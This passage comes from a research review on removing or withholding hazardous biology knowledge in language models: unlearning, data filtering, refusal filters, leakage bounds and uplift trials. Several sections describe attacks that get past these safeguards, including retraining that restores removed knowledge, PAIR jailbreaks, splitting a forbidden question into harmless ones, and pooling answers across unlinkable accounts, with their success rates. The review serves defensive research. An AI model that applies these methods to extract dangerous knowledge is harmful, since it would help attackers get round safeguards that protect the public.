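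*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports the same failure for every method it tested, including its own. But unlearning doesn't need to survive further training if the company keeps the weights private and customers can fine-tune the model only through the company's service. The company can then reapply the unlearning update after each customer's training, which takes little compute. Reapplying it lowered WMDP biology scores even when the customer's data was the hazardous text itself.

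Two methods from later in 2026 reduced recovery without eliminating it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targeted minor components of a model's internal representations, which other methods leave mostly unchanged, and lowered the accuracy models regained on WMDP biology. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) lowered recovery on WMDP in Llama 3.2 3B. Its method also reduced recovery when the further training was unrelated to the removed knowledge. This matters because customers who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can undo unlearning by accident.

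Lee and colleagues showed why adjusting a finished model works so badly. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two gave almost identical predictions. This is the best result that unlearning by changing outputs could achieve. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

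A customer who can only ask questions could hardly tell the two models apart, so the bilingual model satisfies the simulator condition for that customer. But someone with the weights can tell them apart by training each one briefly on Korean.

Next, Lee and colleagues trained a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the oracle's outputs. When it was then trained on Korean, it learned the language about as slowly as the oracle did. The new network never had the old weights, so it could learn only what the oracle's outputs conveyed. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

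In practice there is no oracle to copy, so they used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning as the teacher. The copies were again much harder to retrain than the teacher, and some came close to the oracle. The copying requires a lot of computation, which a developer can reduce by damaging the old network instead of starting with a new one:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · random noise.

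With α = 0 the network is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is completely reinitialized. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, this method was as hard to undo as perfect filtering in the language and arithmetic tests. It used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The gains were smaller for hazardous knowledge. The method made WMDP knowledge slower to return in Gemma 2 2B, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training did.

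### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Instead of making a trained model resemble the comparison model, a developer can train the comparison model and release that. O'Brien and colleagues did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms.
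2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those that seem hazardous.

The strictest filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the main training data, without using the classifier. Another version used the classifier to check flagged documents in the final phase of training, which used selected texts, and kept about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

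The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with two improved versions of the WMDP biology test. One left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, which makes it harder to exploit the wording. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

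They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking produced lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice version, so it would have seemed the better safeguard judged by that test alone. But its effect quickly disappeared when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

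The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the obstacle is still small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such training run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting those texts to be the main obstacle, since WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless material.

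The simulator condition doesn't set how hard retraining should be. Any comparison model will learn virology if someone trains it on virology texts, and that knowledge comes from the texts. Resistance to further training is a separate requirement, which matters mainly for models that anyone can download.

The same reasoning applies to text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the context. With the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, because they could still read facts they hadn't learned. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two held up when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

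O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that looks up dangerous information may add little for someone who could run the same search. The argument is less convincing if that person can find a paper but can't understand it. Giving a filtered model a search engine effectively adds the whole web to its permitted knowledge.

### What filters miss

A filter that discards whole documents throws away useful biology and keeps hazardous sentences in documents about something else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

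A model can learn a surprising amount from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, replacing hazardous ones with a placeholder and keeping the rest of the document. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for an informative test on dangerous biology, so they targeted medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

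With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

Shilov and colleagues train the model on hazardous text but control which weights store what it learns. They reserve a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge. In their main experiment, this part consists of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training on text labelled as hazardous can change only the reserved part. For text labelled as safe, they switch that part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Training on unlabelled text can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved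 weights to zero.

This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. Shilov and colleagues tested it by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they erased the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included just under a million Spanish tokens. Once the reserved part begins to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too.

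Maiwald and colleagues then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. One training run produces two models, one with the knowledge and one without, and the developer could reserve the first for trusted users. They cite July 2026 work by Roland and colleagues that uses the same general approach in language models with up to five billion parameters.

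In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows how much training on the removed subject each model needed to predict text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model.

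| Study and subject | Safeguard | Tokens needed, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 |
| | Filter for biology articles | 85 |
| | Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 |
| | Knowledge in a removable part | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1,030 million parameters | Document filter | 0.10 |
| | Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 |
| | Token filter | 0.23 |
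| | Document filter with gradient ascent | 2.09 |

These results are mainly useful for comparing methods within each study. The same kind of filtering withstood 85 million tokens of retraining in one study and 100,000 in the other, because the studies used different models, texts and training settings. Gradient ascent during pretraining raised the amount of retraining the filtered model could withstand about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, and this advantage grew with the size of the model. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

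Glarou and Jaggi's model was also much worse at medicine than the model that had only been filtered, so it differs from the comparison model by having too little knowledge. Gradient ascent left readable traces of deleted postcodes, so testers should check this model for similar traces before anyone uses the method to remove dangerous knowledge.

### Filtered models in use

Several developers already filter dangerous material out of their training data. Maiwald and colleagues list the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 reports among their examples of filtering in released language models. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mention such filters don't say exactly what they removed or how they measured the effect.

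More is known about specialized biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues studied this safeguard by training versions of an older protein model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as a language model predicts words.

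Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The gap grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Attackers could easily find the data, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences, while its ability to predict the effects of mutations hardly changed for some other families. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its performance on them had the most room to fall. A developer worried about a particular virus would have to test the filter on that virus.

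### Working out what the filter removed

Filtering would achieve little if a capable model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They fine-tuned a language model on statements that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and some other city. No single statement identified the unnamed city, but the model could afterwards name it as Paris and answer questions about it, without having the statements in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. Other models learned that a coin was biased from the results of single tosses, or worked out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

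*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) discusses related results. For instance, models fine-tuned to choose the risky option in every decision could describe themselves as risk-takers, although no training example contained that description.

These experiments show that removing every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough. They are weaker evidence about biology, because the answers were simple. The model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the unnamed city with it. A model whose training data never covered a laboratory method could not connect the hints to something it had already learned, and would have to invent the method.

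When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly at those families, although it still had the others to learn from. They conclude that the models needed data from a family to become good at it. Yet filtered models learned something about viruses from other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' scores for ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The scores of models trained without any viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised the largest filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214.

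This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale. They measured the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which can widen while both improve. A filtered model with a trillion parameters might still know far more about a forbidden subject than an unfiltered one with a billion.

*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that removing the text that supported particular facts had surprisingly little effect. The full model correctly answered questions on only 52 facts that the filtered model missed for one training corpus, and 261 for another. This could mean that the filtered models inferred the removed facts from the remaining text. But the models were poor at facts in general (the better one got 13.4% of the full set right), and the test was multiple-choice. The filter may also have missed some of the relevant sentences.

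A developer has to determine whether a model's hazardous knowledge came from passages the filter missed or from inference, because the two cases call for different responses. If the filter missed hazardous passages, the comparison model was built wrongly and needs a better filter. If the model inferred the knowledge from texts the developer meant to keep, the comparison model was built as intended, and that knowledge is permitted.

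### What the real model may then say

A real model that matches the filtered one is allowed to say anything the filtered one could work out, just as a model is allowed to infer Alice's blood type from her parents' records. This can be too lenient for biology. Suppose the filtered model combines two ordinary textbooks and arrives at a dangerous method one time in ten. The real model is then allowed to do the same, even if the developer carefully removed the papers that describe the method.

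The comparison alone can't reveal this problem, because the two models' outputs match. Experts have to test the filtered model directly and judge whether the best answers it can give are dangerous. If they are, the developer can remove more texts, retrain and test again. Each round requires another training run and removes some ordinary biology, and the next texts to remove may be the ones that medical students learn from. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP scores as their target, which avoided the question of where to stop.

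A developer can give some users access to dangerous knowledge and withhold it from others. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security researchers. O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement, in which everyone uses the filtered model but trusted users can also connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Only the simulator for trusted users, such as virologists, then receives the database.

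## Refusing dangerous questions while answering harmless ones

A virologist who pays for a model wants it to know virology. A developer with such customers may therefore leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model reveals it. The model then has to decline some questions about biology and answer others. Developers mostly train and test this behavior one question at a time, but a person can also learn something forbidden from a series of harmless answers, as the colleague who kept asking about restaurants did.

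### Safeguards that judge one exchange at a time

Refusal training changes the model itself, while filters are separate programs, often smaller language models. An input filter checks each request and blocks those that look dangerous. An output filter checks the reply, which gives it more evidence, but it has to hold the text back until the check is finished, or the user may read part of a reply before the filter blocks it.

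Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company used such safeguards in June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions on some sensitive topics. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and most of those sessions are probably harmless. If the rate were 4% and one session in 10,000 were dangerous, at least 399 of every 400 flagged sessions would be harmless.

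Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, from September, reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch and no critical jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards.) The filters still blocked some harmless uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November biomedical research organizations could apply for the less restricted version through a verification programme.

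Handing a question that the safeguards flag to a weaker model is close to a simulator-based rule. Opus 4.8 is the comparison model, and the service may reveal whatever Opus 4.8 can output. But the rule applies only to flagged questions, and the stronger model answers all the others.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model itself.

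### Learning from harmless answers

Even a perfect filter for single exchanges would leave another problem. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first, a security adversary, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. Each prompt has a set of forbidden replies, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The model is secure if no prompt ever scores 1. Tests that count successful jailbreaks measure this kind of security.

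An inferential adversary wants to know something and doesn't care whether any reply looks forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to defraud elderly people. A model may refuse to explain how, but it will probably describe common scams, because people need to recognize them, and suggest ways to befriend an elderly neighbour, because volunteers ask about that. Neither reply is a guide to fraud, and refusing to give them would mostly hurt honest people.

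Organizations used to anonymize records by removing names, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. Glukhov and colleagues argue that refusing a dangerous question has the same flaw, because it withholds the direct answer but leaves the pieces from which someone can infer it. They conclude that making models more resistant to jailbreaks gives a false sense of safety, even when it succeeds.

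### Measuring what an attacker learns

Suppose a forbidden question has one right answer. Before talking to the model, the attacker gives that answer some probability, called the prior. After the conversation, the attacker gives it a new probability, the posterior. Glukhov and colleagues measure the leak as

posterior × log(posterior / prior).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

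| Prior | Posterior | log(posterior / prior) | Leak, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

The top two rows show why the formula multiplies by the posterior. In both, the right answer has become nine times as likely, so they would be equally serious by the logarithm alone. But the attacker in the top row now knows the answer, while the attacker in the second row still considers it very unlikely.

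The score is negative when a conversation misleads the attacker. Its average over all the replies the model might give can't be negative for an attacker who updates beliefs correctly.

Kaneko and Baldwin counted the bits leaked per question using mutual information, which treats harmless and forbidden answers alike. Glukhov and colleagues count only increases in the attacker's confidence in forbidden answers. If a conversation leaves the attacker certain of a harmless wrong answer, mutual information may be high, but nothing has leaked by their measure.

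In the fourth row, an attacker who goes from 90% to 99% certainty scores only 0.09 nats, although the risk of acting on a wrong answer falls tenfold. This is a weakness because, for a long procedure in which every step has to be right, this last gain could matter more than the first one.

### The question-splitting experiment

To test the idea, Glukhov and colleagues built an attacker from a small open model. The attacker breaks a forbidden question into simpler ones, sends those to a larger model, and uses the replies to answer the original. The larger model supplies knowledge without being given the purpose of the questions.

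The forbidden questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice set for testing unlearning, because its known answers make the leak measurable. The selection includes only questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged as dangerous: 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security. It also excludes any question on which the attacker was already nearly certain of an answer.

Three small models each served as the attacker. The four targets were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, a Llama model with additional refusal training, and a Llama model after unlearning. The attacker could ask at most six questions. Filters checked every question and reply, and the attacker received nothing if a filter rejected either one. For comparison, the same small models also ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until the target complies.

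Question-splitting extracted more information than PAIR on average, and the filters flagged it less often. On one biology question, the attacker initially assigned a probability of 10% to the right answer and 84% to a wrong one. After three questions about background facts, it assigned 98.5% to the right answer, a leak of 2.25 nats.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, an earlier version of the paper, report average leaks for a smaller experiment with one filter:

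| Attack | Attacker's model | Leak, biology | Leak, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Splitting | Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The advantage over PAIR was statistically significant in every comparison except chemistry with Mistral. A leak of 0.95 is large for a question with four options. It would take an attacker from a blind guess of 25% to 81% if the figures are in nats, or to 67% if they are in bits.

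Neither additional refusal training nor unlearning did much to stop the attack. Unlearning cut the target model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 82% to 44%, but the attacker still learned from the target. The unlearned model may have been able to explain the harmless parts of a question it could no longer answer as a whole. It may also have kept more of the hazardous knowledge than its test score reflected, as other models did in relearning tests.

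The attack often failed because the small model generated bad questions. Some left out the context needed to answer them, such as the computer program they referred to. Others repeated the forbidden question, especially in chemistry, where many of the forbidden questions were about a single fact that can't be broken into simpler parts.

The experiment is better evidence about the principle than about real danger. Experts did not consider the WMDP answers dangerous in themselves, and the attacker could see the four options, which a real attacker would have to think of. More importantly, the attacker's improvement was measured only against its own performance before the conversation. The attacker, a small model, might have improved just as much by looking up the same background facts in an encyclopedia, in which case the larger model revealed nothing special.

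### A limit on the total leak

Glukhov and colleagues call their proposed standard information censorship. A provider first lists the forbidden questions and their answers, and describes the possible attackers by their priors. A defence, which may change or withhold the model's replies, meets the standard for k questions with limit ε if

expected leak ≤ ε

for every forbidden question, every prior on the list and every set of k questions. The expected leak is the average over all the replies that the defended model might give.

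Checking every combination of k questions is hopeless, so they prove a bound that starts from single questions. If a defence keeps the expected leak from any one answer below ε, then the leak from k answers is at most

k·ε + the sum, for j = 2 to k, of I(answer j; earlier answers | forbidden answer).

Here I is a version of mutual information. It measures how much the earlier answers help to predict answer j for someone who already knows the forbidden answer. If the answers are independent once the forbidden answer is fixed, I is zero and the leaks add up. With ε = 0.1 nats, six answers leak at most 0.6 nats, enough to move an attacker from 25% to about 64% on a four-option question. After 14 answers the bound exceeds 1.39 nats, the most that an attacker starting from 25% can learn, so it no longer limits the leak.

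The extra terms matter when answers reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of four programmes a patient attends at a clinic. One answer gives the patient's booking code, and another explains what the clinic's codes mean. Either answer alone leaves the attacker with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so ε can be 0. Together they raise that chance to 100%. The bound is still correct, because the extra term for the second answer is 1.39 nats, but a provider who looked only at k·ε would expect no leak.

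A cautious provider can avoid this by listing an attacker who already knows what the codes mean. For that attacker, the booking code alone leaks 1.39 nats, so the defence has to restrict it. But the service must then withhold the code from everyone, including people who have never seen the list of codes. Similarly, with dangerous biology, if the provider assumes attackers have more background knowledge, a larger number of ordinary facts count as the missing piece.

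The bound also assumes that the questions don't depend on earlier answers. The attacker in the experiment wrote its later questions after reading the replies to the earlier ones, so this theorem doesn't cover the attack that motivated it. Differential privacy's simplest composition rule, however, holds even when each question depends on the previous answers.

### Answering one time in ten

Glukhov and colleagues show that at least one defence meets their standard. They adapt randomized response, a method for surveys on sensitive subjects in which chance decides whether a person's reply is informative. The defended service gives the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty reply. The right value is

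t = ε / (the largest expected leak from any one answer),

or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. If the worst answer leaks 1 nat and the limit is 0.1, the service may give the answer only one time in ten. An empty reply is useless to an honest user as well, so the service also loses nine tenths of its value for every question it treats this way.

An attacker who receives an empty reply can ask again, and has a 65% chance of getting the answer within ten attempts. This is consistent with the theorem, under which ten answers can leak ten times as much as one. To keep the total leakage from ten questions below 0.1 nats, the service would have to answer only one question in a hundred.

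The standard also limits only the average. If the worst answer is a complete recipe, a limit of 0.1 nats still allows a model to give one attacker in ten the whole recipe and the other nine nothing, which is disastrous for some kinds of knowledge. The guarantee for Anchored Decoding had a similar flaw, because a limit on average divergence allowed the system to sometimes recite a whole passage.

Nobody would run a chatbot this way, but the construction is useful, mainly because it makes the tradeoff explicit. A provider that knew exactly how much each answer leaked could always answer harmless questions, such as those about soup, and limit only its answers to risky ones. But it would have to calculate the leak for every possible attacker, which is much harder than deciding how often to stay silent.

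### What safety costs harmless users

The loss isn't peculiar to empty replies. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with a limit ε also restricts what honest users can learn, if their questions are related to forbidden ones. For a user with a harmless question, the information gained from one answer is at most the sum of these three amounts:

- the limit ε
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain if someone already knew the forbidden answer
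- what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question, for example by making the attacker more confident in a wrong one

Suppose a vaccine researcher has 2 nats of uncertainty about something, and knowing the forbidden answer would reduce this to 0.5. If ε = 0.1 and the reply contains no information about permitted answers, the researcher can learn at most 0.6 nats. They can't learn the other 1.4 because that would reveal too much to an attacker. Someone who asks for a soup recipe loses nothing, since knowing the forbidden answer would hardly affect their uncertainty about soup.

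If a provider lists several forbidden questions, the one most closely related to the user's question determines how much the model may reveal. A longer list therefore restricts more answers, and a vague entry such as "anything useful for weapons" would restrict answers about much of biology and chemistry.

The theorem depends on the list and the priors. A defence can fully meet the standard and still reveal dangerous information that nobody put on the list. If the provider underestimates what attackers already know, the defence may treat the last fact they need as harmless. Overestimating their knowledge may lead the defence to withhold ordinary facts that wouldn't reveal anything forbidden to a real attacker.

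### The attacker's prior in place of a simulator

Information censorship is closely related to the simulator condition. The leakage formula uses the attacker's prior in place of the simulator, and the logarithm measures how far the real conversation has moved the attacker's beliefs from that prior.

The two definitions differ in the knowledge they permit. The prior contains only what one attacker knows, while a developer can give a simulator any knowledge it chooses to allow, including every biology textbook in a library. Suppose a novice asks three textbook questions and can then answer a forbidden one. Under Glukhov and colleagues' measure, this is a leak. Under the simulator condition, the model has revealed nothing, because a simulator that has the textbooks could have given the same replies.

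One could combine the two by having the attacker put the same questions to a comparison model trained without the dangerous papers, and using the resulting probability as the prior. The formula would then measure only what the real model adds.

The simulator condition also lets a developer test a model without a list of forbidden questions, because the limit δ applies to every fact at once. With δ = 0.05, an attacker who would be right 25% of the time with the simulator is right at most 30% of the time with the real model. The condition compares all the answers together, so it covers booking codes and other puzzles, and it can also cover questions that depend on earlier replies. The developer still has to choose what to leave out of the comparison model, and nobody has proved such a bound for a model that refuses questions.

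### Attackers with many accounts

A service could respond to question-splitting by recording what each person asks and blocking a harmless-looking question if its answer would complete a dangerous set of answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) studies whether this works when attackers can open accounts that the service cannot link to each other.

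The argument compares two worlds. In one, three strangers ask for A, B and C, and each uses only their own answer. In the other, one attacker asks for A, B and C from three accounts and combines the answers outside the service. The service receives the same requests from the same accounts in both worlds, so any rule it applies has the same effect in both. Better analysis of the requests can't help, because every score or summary computed from them would also be the same.

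If the attacker makes only one attempt, with a fixed plan, the outcome depends on how honest people behave. Suppose most honest requests for the same sensitive pieces come from long-standing accounts, and the attacker uses new ones. The service can be strict with new accounts while affecting few honest requests. If honest people also use new accounts, the service has to treat them and the attacker alike.

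Sun and colleagues measured this with 91 tasks that models refuse and whose results a program can check. Completing them all takes 365 pieces, or about four per task. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A usable defence could block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

If a defence can't distinguish the attacker's four requests from harmless ones and blocks 1% of both, all four get through 96% of the time. Allowing a second independent attempt raises the attacker's success rate to 99.8%. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, one of which had exact information about which piece each request would supply. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. Attackers who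 learned from which requests the service blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to a fixed pattern.

The main measure counts an attack as successful once the service has allowed every necessary request, even if the answers are wrong or don't fit together, so real attackers would do somewhat worse. The tasks also end with an output that a computer can test, whereas someone who collects answers about biology still has to do the laboratory work.

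Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs evidence from outside the requests. A service could verify its users' identities, make new accounts expensive or control what people can do with the answers. Verification reduces users' privacy and excludes people who can't prove who they are. Anthropic verifies organizations that want fewer restrictions, but a person who splits a dangerous question into harmless ones would use the public version.

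A refusal system therefore has to identify accounts whose users might pool their answers. This is unnecessary for a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge, because it has none to reveal.

### People with a model and people without one

An uplift trial directly measures what people can learn from a model, whereas the simulator condition and information censorship are meant to predict it. Researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources, set both the same task, and compare the results. The second group corresponds to the simulator, and the internet corresponds to the knowledge the simulator is permitted to use.

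*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and models (77). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together represent how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those safeguards.

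Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without. This difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

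Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

The main result is too imprecise to show that the models gave no uplift, although it is often summarized that way. By a rough calculation, the true difference in completion rates could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the models. A 6-point increase would almost double the rate. Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. A trial the size of the original can therefore reveal a large leak but can't confirm that a model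 meets a strict simulator condition.

Participants also tended to use the models badly or get bad advice from them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Whether the skill or the advice was missing

Some readers took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can learn only by practice and not from text. If so, better models would make little difference. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their analysis is a joint project of the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

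One task required participants to choose the right materials from a list, pick a method for joining them, and then carry out the work. The choice requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the participants with access to models had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most failed during the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. If we count only these 29, the success rate at the bench rises from 21% to 41%. The true effect of bad advice may be smaller, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

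They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle poorly written questions better. The older models revealed little partly because they couldn't answer correctly, so the 2025 result gives little reassurance about current models.

Models already made a large difference in 2025 on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of them for up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without models on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

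The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Participants knew which group they were in, the selection of models changed partway through, and a few people found some of the test questions online. The effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

The models' safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could serve both research and misuse. These models were from 2025 and predated the safeguards that Anthropic described for Fable. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. Like a decoder that recovers only some PINs, an uplift trial gives a lower bound on what can be extracted from a model. The same model may provide more uplift a year later, when people have learned to use it better.

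Anthropic has since run written exercises with stronger models and more experienced people. In the trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models as large as the one by Hong and colleagues.

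### Choosing the comparison group

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have none, so it counts every kind of help as uplift, while the simulator condition counts only help that depends on the dangerous knowledge. A model that knew nothing about viruses could still explain a manual, plan a week's work or suggest why an experiment failed. To separate this help from dangerous knowledge, researchers could add a third group with a filtered model, such as one trained without hazardous biology papers. The difference between the full-model and filtered-model groups would correspond to the leak in the simulator condition. A fourth group could use the full model with its safeguards on, which would show how much of that leak refusals prevent.

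The meaning of "ordinary resources" also changes over time. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their comparison group to avoid the AI summaries that Google now shows with its search results. As capable models become free to download, a developer could argue that the comparison group should have those too, since an attacker would. This is reasonable for judging what one new model adds, but it can hide a cumulative increase. If each of five successive models makes success 1.2 times as likely as the one before, each trial will find only a small uplift, even though the five models together make success about 2.5 times as likely. The whole increase would be visible in a comparison with a group limited to the resources of a fixed year.

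## Asking or training a model to act as if it did not know

A filtered comparison model needs its own training run, and an uplift trial takes weeks and many participants. Using a model as its own simulator, by instructing it to answer as if it lacked the protected knowledge, would take much less work. A developer could use the pretence as a safeguard, or compare the model's ordinary answers with those it gives while pretending to measure how much it reveals. Both uses depend on whether the pretending model answers like one that really lacks the knowledge.

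### Forecasting events that have already happened

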